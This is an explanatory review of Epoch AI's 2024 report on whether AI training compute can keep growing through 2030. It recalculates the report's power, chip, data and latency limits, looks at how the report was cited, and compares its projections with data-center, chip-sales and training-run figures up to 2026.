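# How Epoch AI's 2024 report on AI scaling through 2030 was received

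## What the report asked and what it found

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI and forecasts its development, published "Can AI scaling continue through 2030?" on 20 August 2024. The report estimates how large the biggest AI training runs could become by the end of the decade before electric power, chip production, training data or communication delays limit them. It concludes that a run about 10,000 times the size of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would likely be feasible. Companies that build chips or power plants can see this as a forecast of demand, while people who have to keep an electricity grid stable can see it as cause for alarm.

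### The institute and its question

Epoch AI grew out of a group of volunteers who began compiling data on hundreds of machine-learning models in 2021, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. The *Epoch impact report 2022* dates the founding to April 2022 and mentions a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is still by far Epoch AI's largest donor. Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the report's page, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, lists seven authors: Jaime Sevilla (Epoch AI's co-founder and chief executive), Tamay Besiroglu, Ben Cottier, Josh You, Edu Roldán, Pablo Villalobos and Ege Erdil.

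In *Our funding*, Epoch AI calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good or bad, and says it does not lobby or recommend policies. But it keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, and it sells research to clients from the same circles as its readers: Google DeepMind, the hedge fund Bridgewater, an investment arm of Sequoia Capital, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry. Its client list dates these four engagements to 2024/25 or later, so they bear more on how its work spread than on its August 2024 estimates. Still, a citation from a client is weaker evidence of outside approval than one from someone with no ties to Epoch AI.

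Epoch AI asked whether it was technically feasible for the training compute of the largest AI models to keep growing about fourfold each year through 2030, as it was doing in 2024. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP (floating-point operations), in a training run, the single continuous computation that produces a model from data. GPT-4 probably took around 2e25 FLOP, which is a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Fourfold annual growth is faster than that of mobile phone adoption at its peak in the 1980s, when it doubled each year, or human genome sequencing, which peaked at 3.3 times a year.

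AI chips do most of this arithmetic, and the standard one in 2024 was Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI put the H100's peak speed at 2e15 operations a second in the low-precision format that it expected future runs to use, and assumed that a real run would achieve about 40 percent of the peak. At that rate, a single H100 would need some 800 years to repeat GPT-4's training. Other companies make different chips, and newer chips are faster, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one H100. The largest known AI data center now holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

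A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, or enough for about a million American homes. An H100 chip with its share of cooling and other equipment draws up to 1,700 watts, so a gigawatt can run nearly 600,000 of them. Meta had just trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of the time, on 16,000 H100s, which drew 27 million watts, less than 3 percent of a gigawatt. The report considered much larger facilities for 2030.

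### Four limits, of which the tightest governs

For each limit, Epoch AI estimated what a single developer could obtain in 2030 and calculated the largest training run this would allow. It assumed that a run would last two to nine months, and that one company could secure only about 10 to 40 percent of the power and chips available for AI because its rivals would hold the rest. It gave the results as 80% intervals, ranges it thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. The last column below shows each interval as a multiple of GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP.

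| Limit | What one run could draw on in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP, 80% interval) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency wall | Set by delays, whatever the supply | 3e30 to 1e32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

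Tokens are the pieces of text, or their equivalent in images and video, that a model learns from. The latency wall is a limit on training compute. Some steps of a training run must happen in sequence, and each takes a minimum amount of time, so beyond a certain point adding chips no longer allows a larger run to finish in the same time.

The smallest of the four figures sets the size of a training run. A developer with enough data for 1e31 FLOP but only enough electricity for 1e29 is limited to a run of 1e29. In the table, the interval for power starts and ends lowest. It ends below the point where the interval for the latency wall begins, which is why Epoch AI treated latency as a distant concern. The estimate for data is harder to compare with the others because its interval spans more than three orders of magnitude. Its low end is below that of chips, so a shortage of data could prevent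 a run for which there were enough chips.

Epoch AI accordingly expected power to be the first limit on scaling and chip production the second. The midpoint of the power interval, on a logarithmic scale, is 2e29 FLOP, the number in the report's headline. Both this estimate and the ranking deliberately assumed that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. Epoch AI thought that a developer who paid for new power stations and planned three to five years ahead could get considerably more. It also judged power easier to expand than chip production, because many companies generate electricity, whereas the chip industry had already turned over to data-center chips most of its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one chip. The wide power interval also depends on distributed training, in which one run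 is spread over data centers in different places. A single campus of 1 to 5 GW would support only 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP.

Epoch AI was less concerned about power in its September 2025 follow-up, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. It wrote that power was unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028 and that the problem seemed solvable after that. Anyone who cites Epoch AI for the claim that electricity will hold AI back is relying on the 2024 report.

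### Ten thousand times GPT-4

Epoch AI compared a training run of 2e29 FLOP with earlier models to show its scale, and this comparison became the most widely repeated part of the report. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 with around 2e21 FLOP and GPT-4 in 2023 with about 2e25, 10,000 times as much. A run of 2e29 would be 10,000 times larger again. GPT-2 produced rudimentary text, while GPT-4 could solve sophisticated problems. Epoch AI suggested that the end of the decade might bring an equally drastic advance if developers pursued this scale.

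The arithmetic is sound, but it could mislead readers about pace and ability. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years, with computation growing by a factor of ten a year. The step from GPT-4 to a run of 2e29 in 2030 would take seven years, at a little under a factor of four a year. The four limits determine how much computation a developer could buy, but they don't show what a model would do with it. Epoch AI was extrapolating from past experience when it suggested that the second factor of 10,000 would bring as much improvement as the first. It kept the claim conditional ("we might see"), but a citation can easily repeat the claim without the condition.

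The number 2e29 has a second source, which readers of the headline alone will miss. The authors took the largest run for which they had a good figure, 3.8e25 FLOP in 2024, and let it grow at the measured rate of 4.1 times a year for six years:

3.8e25 × 4.1⁶ ≈ 1.8e29, or roughly 2e29 FLOP.

This calculation only extends the existing trend and does not account for power, chips, data or latency. Epoch AI estimated those four limits separately and found that they would allow a training run of about the same size, so they would not stop the trend before 2030. It did not find room for the trend to accelerate. A developer who reached 2e29 FLOP in 2030 would only have kept up the pace of the preceding years.

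If power is at the low end of its interval, 2e28 FLOP, the largest run of 2030 would be about a ninth of what the trend requires, or a year and a half behind. At the high end, power would allow a run larger than the trend requires by a similar margin. The trend can therefore probably continue, with a real chance that it falls behind by a year or two.

Training compute has not fallen behind the report's projection so far. Epoch AI now estimates that compute for training leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. It estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP. Reaching 2e29 FLOP from there would take a 400-fold increase, or around four more years at the recent pace.

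### What "feasible" leaves open

Epoch AI did not forecast that anyone would train a model at this scale. It concluded that power, chips, data and latency would probably allow such a run if someone were willing to pay for it. It put the price of the necessary chips at around $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted six months instead of three. It argued briefly that the economic payoff could justify such sums, but called the investment only "at least plausible" and wrote that a thorough analysis of investment decisions was "beyond the scope of this report."

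Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up argued that scaling was "likely to continue" through 2030, with training runs of about 1e29 FLOP on clusters costing more than $100 billion. Those runs are half as large as the one in the 2024 report, but the claim is much stronger because it concerns what developers will do as well as what they could do. The two reports share an institute, a target year and much of their subject, so readers could easily credit the 2024 report with a forecast it does not contain.

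The wording varies within the 2024 report. Near the beginning, runs of 2e29 FLOP "will likely be feasible," and in the next sentence models of that size are "very likely possible." In the conclusion, the main result is that runs "of up to 2e29 FLOP will be feasible," without "likely," but the next sentence describes such a model as "likely feasible." "Up to" also turns the number from a central estimate into a ceiling, although the report's own intervals leave room for runs several times larger. The Decoder's *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030*, an early press summary, kept "up to" and softened the verb to "could be technically feasible." The report is inconsistent enough that all of these wordings are fair to some line of it.

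Epoch AI concluded that the constraints "still permit AI labs to scale at 4x/year through this decade" and, in the same sentence, that they "present major challenges that will need to be addressed to continue progress." Almost anyone could use part of that sentence to support their position. An investor could quote the first part, for example, and a regulator the second.

For each document that cites the institute, we therefore need to check which work it cites, which number it uses and which caveats it keeps. A direct citation refers to the August 2024 report itself. Epoch AI also publishes databases, the 2025 follow-up and a joint study with EPRI, so a footnote that reads only "Epoch AI" could refer to any of them. A similar claim about power or chips is not evidence of influence, since a writer may make it without drawing on the institute at all. The number may be 2e29 FLOP, the factor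 of 10,000, the fourfold yearly growth or a figure in gigawatts, which is often all that an energy analyst needs. A single line on a slide can easily leave out the word "likely," the 80% intervals and the fact that the report does not address investment decisions.

Last, readings differ in what the writer concludes. In a warning reading, the writer uses the report to argue that scaling faces limits, or that its pace or its load on the grid calls for caution. In a business-case reading, the writer uses it to argue that building chips, data centers or power plants for AI will be profitable. Some writers will do neither and only want a number for a chart.

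## How the power limit was calculated

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 would need about 6 GW of power. It separately estimated that a single developer in the United States could probably obtain about 8 GW. Both numbers are rough and the gap between them is small, which helps explain why Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on scaling.

### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

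The calculation starts with the power that Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B. Of the 1,700 watts for each of its 16,000 H100s, the chip itself accounted for up to 700. The servers and network equipment around it nearly doubled that, and cooling and power distribution added another fifth:

16,000 × 1,700 W ≈ 27 MW

A run of 2e29 FLOP would be about 5,000 times larger. With the same chips and methods, and over the same 72 days, it would need roughly 140 GW, more than a quarter of the average output of all American power plants in 2023. Epoch AI expected three developments to reduce the power needed.

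The computing speed that chips deliver per watt had grown 28 percent a year since 2010, and six more years at that rate would multiply it by a little over four. Developers were also starting to train with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers that Meta had used for Llama. The 8-bit numbers are less precise, but an H100 can process twice as many of them per second. Training runs had also been getting about 20 percent longer each year, which would triple their length by 2030, from Llama's 72 days to about seven months.

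4 × 2 × 3 = 24

5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 200

200 × 27 MW ≈ 6 GW

(The rounded numbers give 5.4 GW. The true ratio between the two runs is closer to 5,300, which brings the result to 6.)

Epoch AI counted all three factors as gains in power efficiency, but a longer training run doesn't save energy. It uses fewer chips for more time, so the developer needs a smaller grid connection but uses the same amount of electricity overall. If runs stayed at 72 days, the power requirement would be 18 GW. In a later analysis of run lengths, Epoch AI found that longer runs had contributed about a third of all scaling since 2018, and considered what would happen if runs stopped getting longer around 2027. Either training compute would grow more slowly or developers would have to use more chips at once, and so more power.

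Epoch AI's *AI energy use* now estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, while the 2024 calculation assumed 28 percent. Over six years, the higher rate would multiply efficiency by about 7.5 and reduce the 6 GW to a little over 3 GW.

Later estimates have been both above and below 6 GW. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes an April 2025 Epoch AI paper, which projected that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 GW if trends continued. The joint study with EPRI forecast that a leading training run would need more than 4 GW, according to Modern Power Systems. For comparison, all American data centers consumed about 20 GW on average in 2024, and a very large aluminum smelter, among the factories that use the most power, takes around 1 GW.

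### What one campus could draw

A data-center campus can get its electricity directly from a power station next door or through the local grid. Epoch AI found few opportunities for direct supply. Amazon owned a campus in Pennsylvania with a contract for up to 960 MW from the neighboring nuclear plant, 35 times what the Llama cluster needed. But two utilities were challenging the deal and wanted to limit Amazon to 300 MW, because they thought the contract let the company avoid its share of grid costs. At least 27 American power stations had a capacity above 2.5 GW, though long-term contracts probably committed much of their output already. New stations of this size were rare. Epoch AI could find only two above 3 GW built since 2000, both in Florida, and one of these took about five years to build.

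Epoch AI estimated what a local grid could supply by looking at Northern Virginia, where nearly 300 data centers shared about 5 GW. Dominion, the main utility there, expected its data-center load to quadruple in fifteen years, or grow about 10 percent a year. At that pace the region would have close to 10 GW by 2030. A single campus, or several on one local grid, could hardly exceed this, since they would then be using as much power as the world's best-known data-center district.

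The range of 1 to 5 GW for one campus comes from less formal evidence. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility company, had said that sites for a 1 GW data center existed but that a 5 GW site would be hard to find. The top of the range rests on that opinion and on press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a campus, called Stargate, that might need up to 5 GW by 2030.

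The upper part of the resulting range, 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, depends heavily on how long a training run lasts. Five gigawatts can power about 2.9 million H100s. Chips four times as efficient would do the work of nearly 12 million H100s with the same power. If they use 8-bit numbers and achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, they perform about 8e28 FLOP in 100 days. (Epoch AI's own figure is 7e28.) To reach the headline number of 2e29, a developer with one 5 GW campus would have to use all of it to train a single model for around 300 days. That is a little longer than the two to nine months that Epoch AI assumed elsewhere. Epoch AI also doubted that any run would last more than a year, because developers would want to start again with the better methods discovered in the meantime.

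### Spreading the run over several sites

A developer that trains one model at several data centers can draw on several grids. To calculate how much power this could provide, Epoch AI started with the power capacity of all US data centers, subtracted the capacity used for other work, and estimated how much of the remainder one company could devote to a single training run.

They put current capacity at about 40 GW. Data centers consumed a little over 20 GW on average, but they rarely use all the power that they could. Dominion said that its customers used 60 percent of their capacity, and experts told the authors 40 to 50 percent, so a consumption of 20 GW implies a capacity of 33 to 50. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, had counts that fitted this: about 36 GW in North America at the end of 2023 and 48 GW planned for the end of 2024. Only 3 GW of the 2023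 total belonged to AI data centers. The rest of the calculation is short:

Total capacity in 2030: 40 GW × 1.15⁶ ≈ 90 GW

Needed for other uses: 37 GW × 1.08⁶ ≈ 60 GW

Left for AI: 90 − 60 = 30 GW

Largest training run: 30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

The 33 percent was Epoch AI's best guess at Google's share of the world's AI chips, the largest of any company at the beginning of 2024. Epoch AI used share of chips as a stand-in for share of power because it had better data on chips. The 80 percent is the share of its computing capacity that a company would use to train new models, with the rest serving existing models to customers. Training would get most of the capacity because, if training compute quadruples every year, serving last year's models takes only a small part of this year's capacity. Epoch AI's worked example gives three quarters for training, so 80 percent is slightly high.

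The 30 GW for AI is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small changes in either have a big effect on it. Epoch AI thought that data-center capacity could grow by 10 to 30 percent a year. At 10 percent, the total in 2030 would be about 71 GW and the largest run could use only 3 GW, compared with 193 GW and 35 GW at 30 percent. Uncertainty about this growth rate therefore accounts for most of the published range of 2 to 45 GW. If the power for other uses grew by 11 percent a year instead of 8, AI would get about 21 GW instead of 30.

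The interval comes from a simulation, for which Epoch guessed a low, middle and high value for each input and how the inputs would vary together. One of these guesses looks odd. Epoch wrote that developers would train for longer if power were scarce, which should mean longer runs when the power supply grows slowly. But it gave run length and power growth a positive correlation, so longer runs tend to coincide with faster growth. This makes the range of possible training runs wider at both ends than Epoch's reasoning supports.

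Data centers that train one model together each process part of a batch of data, then exchange their results and update the model before starting the next batch. Epoch AI checked whether distance or the capacity of the cables would make this too slow. On an 11,000 km fiber loop connecting the main American data-center regions, the signals for one update would take 110 milliseconds. That allows around 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a training run of about 6e31 FLOP, so delay is no obstacle at the scale the report considers.

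Cable capacity, or bandwidth, is a tighter limit. With one 2024 network switch at each connection, an exchange would take about five seconds for a model with 16 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers), and the largest possible run would be 3e28 FLOP, well short of 2e29. But operators can install many switches side by side, and switches were getting 1.4 to 1.6 times faster each year. Together, these raise the limit for 2030 to between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP. The extra fiber is cheap compared with the chips.

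Google had already used several data centers to train its Gemini Ultra model, though it did not say how far apart they were. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, describes a 10 GW training run using spare capacity at 23 gas power plants connected by 4,800 km of fiber. Epoch AI finds the plan technically feasible but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they try anything like it.

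### Whose forecasts went in

Most of the growth rates in the calculation came from utilities, a bank and other outside analysts:

| Forecaster | What it said | Where it entered the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 36 GW of data-center capacity at the end of 2023, of which 3 GW for AI; 8 percent yearly growth outside AI | Starting capacity; power for other uses |
| Dominion | Data-center demand growing 10 to 15 percent a year | Local supply; national growth rate |
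| NOVEC, a smaller Virginia utility | 17 percent a year | National growth rate |
| Goldman Sachs, the investment bank | Data-center consumption growing 15 percent a year, to 400 terawatt-hours in 2030; nearly 11 percent outside AI | National growth rate; power for other uses |
| EPRI | 15 percent a year if AI expands rapidly | National growth rate |
| NextEra's chief executive | Sites exist for 1 GW, but 5 GW is hard | Size of a single campus |

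The International Energy Agency and the consultancy McKinsey also supplied estimates of current consumption. Most of the sources were forecasting how much electricity data centers would use, while Epoch AI wanted to know how much they could get. It acknowledged this difference and called its figure "arguably conservative" because a supplier may be able to deliver more than anyone has yet asked for. Georgia Power, for example, had raised its forecast of new demand seventeenfold within 18 months.

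The forecasts are also not fully independent of one another. A bank may base its growth rate partly on utilities' plans, and utilities base those plans on requests from data-center developers, some of whom apply in several places for the same project. Several forecasts near 15 percent could therefore all reflect the same optimism. Two of the forecasters, Goldman Sachs and EPRI, also belong to groups that later read the report, so their agreement with it may partly reflect their own forecasts.

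### Money, time and the grid

Epoch AI also considered whether a developer could pay for more power stations. An H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts. A gas power plant that captures its carbon emissions would cost about $2,500 per kilowatt, or around $4,000 per chip, and nine months of electricity would add about $2,000. Together, the plant and electricity would cost about 20 percent of the chip's price. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 a dollar would buy eight times as much computing speed, and each unit of speed would need a quarter of the power. Each dollar of chips would then need twice as much power as in 2024, raising the cost of power to about 40 percent of the cost of the chips.

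A company that can already pay for the chips could afford this. The estimate is high in one respect, because it assigns the power plant's whole cost to a single training run, although the plant would outlast several generations of chips. However, nobody had yet used carbon capture on gas plants at scale, so its price was theoretical. Without carbon capture, the plant would cost only about $900 per kilowatt.

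Time was the greater difficulty. Epoch AI thought that builders could put up a gas or solar plant in under two years, but the equipment that connects it to a data center takes longer:

- New transmission lines took about 10 years and often met political opposition.
- New power plants had recently waited an average of five years for interconnection, the approval and work needed to join the grid.
- Transformers, which change the voltage of the current, could take up to two years to arrive.

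Carbon pledges could narrow the choice of fuel. The US government aimed for carbon-free electricity by 2035, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon had promised to be carbon neutral by 2030, though Epoch AI suspected that these promises might not hold under enough economic pressure. Gas would also need new pipelines, which NextEra's chief executive saw as an obstacle, though he had a commercial interest in the matter because his company is a large builder of wind and solar farms. AI developers also couldn't simply outbid other customers for existing power, because state commissions oversee what American utilities charge.

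There were also reasons for optimism. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year, so rapid construction had a precedent. Projects with a combined capacity of 1,480 GW were waiting for interconnection. Developers usually withdraw most such projects, but a small part of that capacity would cover the needs of AI. Epoch AI found this potential growth too uncertain to model and relied on the outside forecasts, so its power limit is lower than its cost calculations would suggest.

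### Data centers since 2024

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle, the largest AI data center of November 2026, at about 1,037 MW. Amazon built it for the AI developer Anthropic. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is second at about 946 MW. These figures include only the computing hardware. With cooling and other overhead, which the 2024 report included, New Carlisle comes to about 1.2 GW. That puts it within the range of 1 to 5 GW for a single campus more than three years before 2030.

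According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The power for the largest training run would have to grow at almost the same pace, by a factor of about 2.4 a year, to get from 27 MW to 6 GW in six years. The data centers also started from a higher level. On the report's path, the largest run of 2026 would need only about 160 MW, an eighth of what New Carlisle can draw.

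More efficient chips have helped. Colossus 2 uses less power than New Carlisle but has more computing capacity, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Its hardware uses around 630 watts to match the speed of one H100, which itself needs nearly 1,400 watts. If these estimates are right, Colossus 2 has already achieved more than half of the fourfold gain in efficiency that Epoch AI expected by 2030. Epoch AI thinks its power figures have an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. In June 2026, it calculated that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. This is somewhat slower than the fourfold annual growth in training compute, but longer training runs could make up the difference.

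Known plans for the next two years point to slower growth. The largest known site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of computing hardware in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be around 3,500 MW by then. Other sites may still appear, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has begun. But a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so little time remains to start one that would be ready in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also estimates that its database contains only 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

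The 5 GW Stargate campus that the press reported in 2024 has not appeared as a single site. OpenAI now uses the name for a $500 billion program across seven American sites, which should together exceed 9 GW by 2029. The largest, in New Mexico, has a planned capacity of 1.75 GW. To train one model with 5 GW, OpenAI will have to spread the run over several sites.

Announced totals also overstate how much power data centers are likely to use. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. Only a quarter of the planned power would then be in use.

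The two main inputs to the 8 GW estimate have moved in opposite directions since 2024. AI data centers worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW by the end of 2025, as much as the 2024 report expected for the United States alone in 2030. Epoch AI estimated this figure from chip sales, multiplying the power of the chips by 2.5 to include the rest of the data center. But no AI developer seems to use a third of this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers combined. The report's 33 percent referred to the share of chips a company owned, and Google rents many of its chips to others. If a developer had 15 percent of worldwide capacity and put 80 percent of its share into one training run, worldwide capacity would have to be about 67 GW, rather than 30 GW, for the run to reach 8 GW.

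### Training runs since 2024

If the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.1 each year from 3.8e25 FLOP in 2024, it should reach about 1.6e26 in 2025 and 6.4e26 in 2026. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 1e26 FLOP in training (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). Grok 4 followed later that year with about 5e26, roughly three times the projected level for 2025 and a little below the level for 2026.

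Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone has since trained a larger model, because many developers do not disclose how much compute they use. Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable models it counted for 2023. Its *AI scaling*, a list of its research up to November 2026, contains no new estimate for a largest run, and none for closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. We therefore cannot compare the report's projected path with actual runs for 2026.

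On the report's assumptions about 8-bit arithmetic and utilization, Colossus 2 has enough hardware to complete a training run of about 1e28 FLOP in 100 days. That is 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and the 4.1-fold trend does not reach it until 2028. But companies also use these sites to serve customers and run experiments, and may never give all the chips to one model.

Developers have had reasons not to train much larger models. Josh You, who co-wrote the 2024 report, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that AI companies were using a lot of their compute for experiments to find the best training methods. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Since 2024, electricity has limited the largest known training runs less than developers' own choices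 about how to use their compute.

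## How the chip, data and latency limits were calculated

Power set the lowest of Epoch AI's four limits, at 2e29 FLOP, so the other three mainly show how much larger a training run could be if a developer had enough electricity. The median estimate for chips was 9e29 FLOP, four and a half times the power limit. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the interval is about 3e30 FLOP for data and 2e31 for latency. Chip supply has since grown at a rate in the upper half of the range the report assumed. The data and latency estimates have held up less well because they describe models that learn mainly from existing text, images and video.

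### What holds back chip production

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, cuts the dies from silicon wafers, each of which yields about 28 usable H100 dies. It then joins the dies and memory in a packaging step it calls CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM.

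Nvidia could get enough wafers in 2024, but packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were harder to expand. The 2 million H100s that Nvidia might ship that year would take roughly 71,000 wafers, about 5 percent of TSMC's yearly capacity for chips of that generation. If Nvidia needed more, it could probably outbid the makers of phone chips. A new packaging plant needs complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff, and the memory makers had already sold nearly all the HBM they would make until 2026.

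Epoch AI therefore tied growth in AI chip production to these two steps. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60 percent a year through 2026. SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow by 60 percent a year, and an analyst firm expected HBM production to grow by 45 percent. Revenue forecasts implied similar growth. TSMC expected the AI server market to grow by 50 percent a year, and AMD expected the data-center chip market to grow by 70 percent. After allowing for higher prices, Epoch AI converted these forecasts into 35 and 60 percent more chips a year, although the formula in its notes gives 45 percent for TSMC. It settled on a range of 30 to 100 percent annual growth in chip production, and assumed that each year's new chips would be 44 percent faster than the previous year's.

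Epoch AI checked wafer supply separately. TSMC's investment had been growing by 15 percent a year and its wafer capacity by 8 percent. If investment grew by 50 percent a year to keep up with the AI market, the same ratio would give about 27 percent more wafers each year. Epoch AI used a more cautious 5 to 20 percent for the most advanced wafers, assumed a fifth of them would go to AI chips, and found that wafer supply would hardly restrict AI chip production before 2030.

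### From the world's chips to one training run

A run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 16 million H100-equivalents if it lasts six months:

2e15 FLOP per second × 40% utilization = 8e14 FLOP per second

8e14 × 16 million seconds ≈ 1.3e22 FLOP per chip

2e29 ÷ 1.3e22 ≈ 16 million chips

Epoch AI rounded this up to "almost 20M." If one developer could get a fifth of the world's chips, such a run would require a worldwide total of nearly 100 million H100-equivalents.

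The report has another figure of 100 million that is easy to confuse with this one. It is the median projection of how many H100-equivalents a single developer could devote to one run in 2030, after rivals have taken their share of the chips and the developer has set some aside to serve customers. That median comes from a simulation, but the middle values of the inputs nearly reproduce it. Epoch AI projected that all the AI chips in the world could perform between 2e30 and 4e31 FLOP a year. The middle of that range, about 9e30, corresponds to about 350 million H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilization.

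350 million × 33% × 80% ≈ 90 million, or roughly 100 million

100 million × 8e14 FLOP per second × 4.3 months ≈ 9e29 FLOP

The 4.3 months is the midpoint of the assumed range of two to nine months, again on a logarithmic scale. The 33 percent is Google's share, also used in the power estimate, and is based on Google having 400,000 to 1.4 million of the 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI gave two inconsistent ranges around this share. In the chapter on chips, 10 to 40 percent is the share one company owns before it sets aside any chips for customers. In an appendix, 16 to 40 percent is the share left for training after the company has set those chips aside.

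The 350 million is plausible at the report's growth rates. Suppose the world made 2 million H100s in 2024, and that chip production then grew by 60 percent a year while each year's chips were 44 percent faster than the last. Output in H100-equivalents would grow by a factor of 2.3 a year, and the cumulative total would reach about 230 million by the end of 2029 and 530 million by the end of 2030. If chip production grew by only 30 percent a year, the total for 2030 would be 180 million, and if it grew by 100 percent, the total would be 1.7 billion. More than half of the 530 million would be made in 2030, so a one-year delay would cut the available chips by more than half.

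Epoch AI also considered an extreme case in which TSMC used all its most advanced capacity for AI chips from 2024 on. The largest possible run would then be between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP, about ten times the main estimate.

### More packaging, too little memory

TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity faster than it planned in 2024. It does not publish that capacity, so these figures are outside estimates. The figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI, which drew on SemiWiki and the market research firm TrendForce. The 2026 figure is TrendForce's, as reported in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*.

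| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | about 160 percent |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | about 85 percent |
| 2026 (expected) | 120,000 to 140,000 | about 85 percent |

Growth in 2024 was well above the assumed range of 30 to 100 percent. Even the expansion the report expected that year, from about 14,500 wafers a month to 34,000, exceeded that range. Growth in the following two years is near the top of the range.

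Sales were also higher than expected. The report cited expectations of 1.5 to 2 million H100s for 2024, but Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.7 million H100s and closely related H200s. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the world's stock had tripled within the year. The middle path above, added to the chips that existed at the start of 2024, would have given only 8 to 10 million. This is partly because the calculation for that path starts with Nvidia's H100s alone and omits the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Google's chips have become a large part of supply. Broadcom, which helps make them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

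Growth rates for AI chips depend on what is counted, and the best figure to compare with the report is the computing power of all chips sold in a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that this has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The report's assumptions imply growth of 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Chip numbers and chip speed both contributed, and each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year in the leading AI supercomputers, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). All these figures are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers most sales from revenue, with error ranges that typically span a factor of two, and it counts H100-equivalents by each chip's peak speed on paper.

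If sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, the world would pass 100 million H100-equivalents during 2027. A developer with a fifth of them could then train a model with 2e29 FLOP three years earlier than the report required. But no developer has that large a share. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when roughly 12 to 16 million were in operation. For a developer with OpenAI's share to train the same model, the world would need about 130 to 200 million, which it would have by 2028 at the same growth rate.

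Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the full text of the 2025 follow-up, estimates that a leading training run occupied about 2.5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity while in progress. The 2024 report allowed for 26 percent. Developers could therefore make their largest runs about ten times larger without any increase in chip production, but they would have to take chips from experiments and customers, or from other companies.

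Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main limit on chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) replacing it during 2025. New American export controls had stopped HBM sales to China, which freed some supply, but Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were building chips that need much more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the H200. By the second half of 2025, the four companies used nearly all the world's HBM. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs grew from 52 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025.

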